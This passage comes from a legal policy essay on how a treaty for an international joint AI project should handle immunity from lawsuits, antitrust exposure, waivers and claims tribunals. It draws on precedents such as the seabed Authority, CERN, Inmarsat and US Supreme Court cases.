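Congress could instead set up a government corporation to run the partnership. An excluded firm should read the statute closely, because even if it allows suits against the corporation, the antitrust laws may not apply. Flamingo Industries made mail sacks for the US Postal Service until the Postal Service ended its contract. Flamingo sued, claiming that the Postal Service was trying to create a monopoly in mail sacks. In *U.S. Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court agreed that Congress had allowed people to sue the Postal Service, but rejected the antitrust claim because the Postal Service was part of the federal government and the antitrust laws did not apply to it.

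In 2006, Congress made the Postal Service subject to antitrust law for products outside its legal monopoly, such as parcel delivery. A statute creating an AI corporation could draw a similar line, exempting the ban on outside training from antitrust law but not the sale of AI services. That would help firms that competed with the corporation by building applications or running older models, but it would do less for firms that wanted to train frontier models.

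### The drafting choices

The treaty system for the deep seabed has many of the features a joint AI project would need. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. The convention also provides for a commercial arm, the Enterprise, which is supposed to mine there itself. The Authority therefore decides whether to admit companies that would compete with its own business.

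The Authority is immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity. But if a company sponsored by a member state meets the conditions for a mining contract and is refused one, it can take the Authority to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The Enterprise has much less immunity. Plaintiffs can sue it in any member state where it has an office, has signed a contract for goods or services, or does other business. These rules are largely untested because the Enterprise has never mined anything, but they show that states can agree to let companies sue over a refusal.

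The founders of an AI project would first need to settle what its immunity clause covers. They could protect decisions about safety, security and membership, and exclude purchases, sales and the use of other people's technology, whereas CERN's protocol protects all "official activities". Judges would then hear much less argument about whether an activity is commercial. Borderline cases would still be disputed, for example if the project refused on safety grounds to sell to a customer that was also a competitor.

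The treaty should also specify who can waive immunity. If the project's board decided by simple majority, the United States could waive it alone under Forethought's plan. An American firm with connections in the administration might then be allowed to sue while a Canadian firm with the same complaint was not. A standing waiver for defined types of claim would treat both firms equally. The waiver should explicitly include claims by firms without a contract, because American judges tend to read a general waiver as covering only those who do business with the organization.

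A claims tribunal matters most to these firms. The seabed chamber would be a good starting point, but its sponsorship rule would be a serious problem for an AI developer, whose own government may have helped shut it out. The chamber also may not substitute its own judgment for the Authority's on discretionary matters. An AI tribunal would need a similar limit, since its judges should not decide which developers are safe enough to join. They could still check whether the project had followed its published criteria, used confidential applications properly and kept rival developers out of the decision.

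The seat makes little difference to an excluded firm if the treaty gives the project absolute immunity and creates a good tribunal, but it matters a great deal if the treaty covers neither. In that case, an American seat brings restrictive immunity and American evidence rules, while a Swiss seat brings near-absolute immunity with a human rights argument against it. Founders who expect lawsuits therefore have a reason to choose Geneva, and a firm should watch for late changes to the headquarters agreement as well as the treaty.

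Finally, the founders could put the project's sales in a separate company without immunity. Inmarsat, a treaty organization that provided satellite communications for ships, did something similar in 1999. It transferred its satellites and business to a private company, and a small treaty organization remained to make sure the company kept providing distress services. An AI project could keep training and safety decisions in the treaty body and have an ordinary company sell access to the models. Customers and competitors could then sue the company over its prices, contracts and sales methods.

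The project could also use this separation to avoid paying judgments. If the treaty body owned the data centers and the models, and the company only rented them, a firm that won a large judgment against the company might find nothing to seize, as the Tin Council's creditors did. The company should therefore own enough property or carry enough insurance to cover likely claims. An excluded firm would also need a remedy against the treaty body for any stolen methods used in training, since the company might truthfully say that it had only sold the result.

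### Should the project have strong immunity?

The usual argument for immunity is that no member's courts should control a project that belongs to all the members. This is fairly convincing for a project with nine members, but less so when one member holds most of the votes, because the project would depend heavily on that state whatever the courts did. The smaller members might even want outside judges to have some power over the project.

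Secrecy is a more serious concern, but courts can protect secrets without dismissing every case at the start. A lawsuit over stolen methods could require the project to reveal how it trains its models, and hostile governments would want to read the court file. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors and the Navy were in a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court held that judges could not resolve part of the dispute without exposing military secrets, so it gave neither side relief on that part. The ruling was hard on the contractors, but it affected only one dispute, whereas absolute immunity would also stop a cloud provider from suing over an unpaid bill. A project in Geneva could not rely on this American rule, so its treaty would need its own procedure for secret evidence.

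The case for immunity is strongest when it comes to court orders. Suppose the project withdraws a model because the model has started helping users design pathogens, and a customer asks a judge to keep the service running. Few judges could assess the danger in a few days, and a mistake could be catastrophic. A judge deciding whether to make the project hand its model to a rival would face the same problem.

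But this is an argument against injunctions, and a treaty could rule those out while still allowing damages. US patent law already treats the federal government this way, since section 1498 gives patent owners compensation but does not let them stop the use. The threat of a huge award might also discourage the project from withdrawing a dangerous model, but the treaty could cap damages for safety decisions or exclude them where the project acted in good faith.

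The main argument against strong immunity is that the project would be a monopoly with little outside control. Private monopolists face antitrust suits, and governments that run monopolies usually face voters and their own courts. A joint AI project with absolute immunity and a training ban would answer only to its member governments, which would share its profits and might be glad to see its competitors disappear. It could also describe almost any commercial decision as a safety measure, and outsiders could not get the evidence to show otherwise. Intelsat's members openly reviewed their competitors' plans for economic harm, and an AI project's members could do the same while citing security as the reason.

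Defenders of immunity can reply that legislatures would supervise the project through its budget, and that the stakes are too high to let companies delay it in court. Budget hearings are a real check, but they are poorly suited to finding out whether an engineer used one firm's stolen files. Lawsuits are also much less likely to delay the project if courts can award only money. On balance, the arguments support strong protection for training and safety decisions, and much less for the project's purchases, sales and use of other people's technology.
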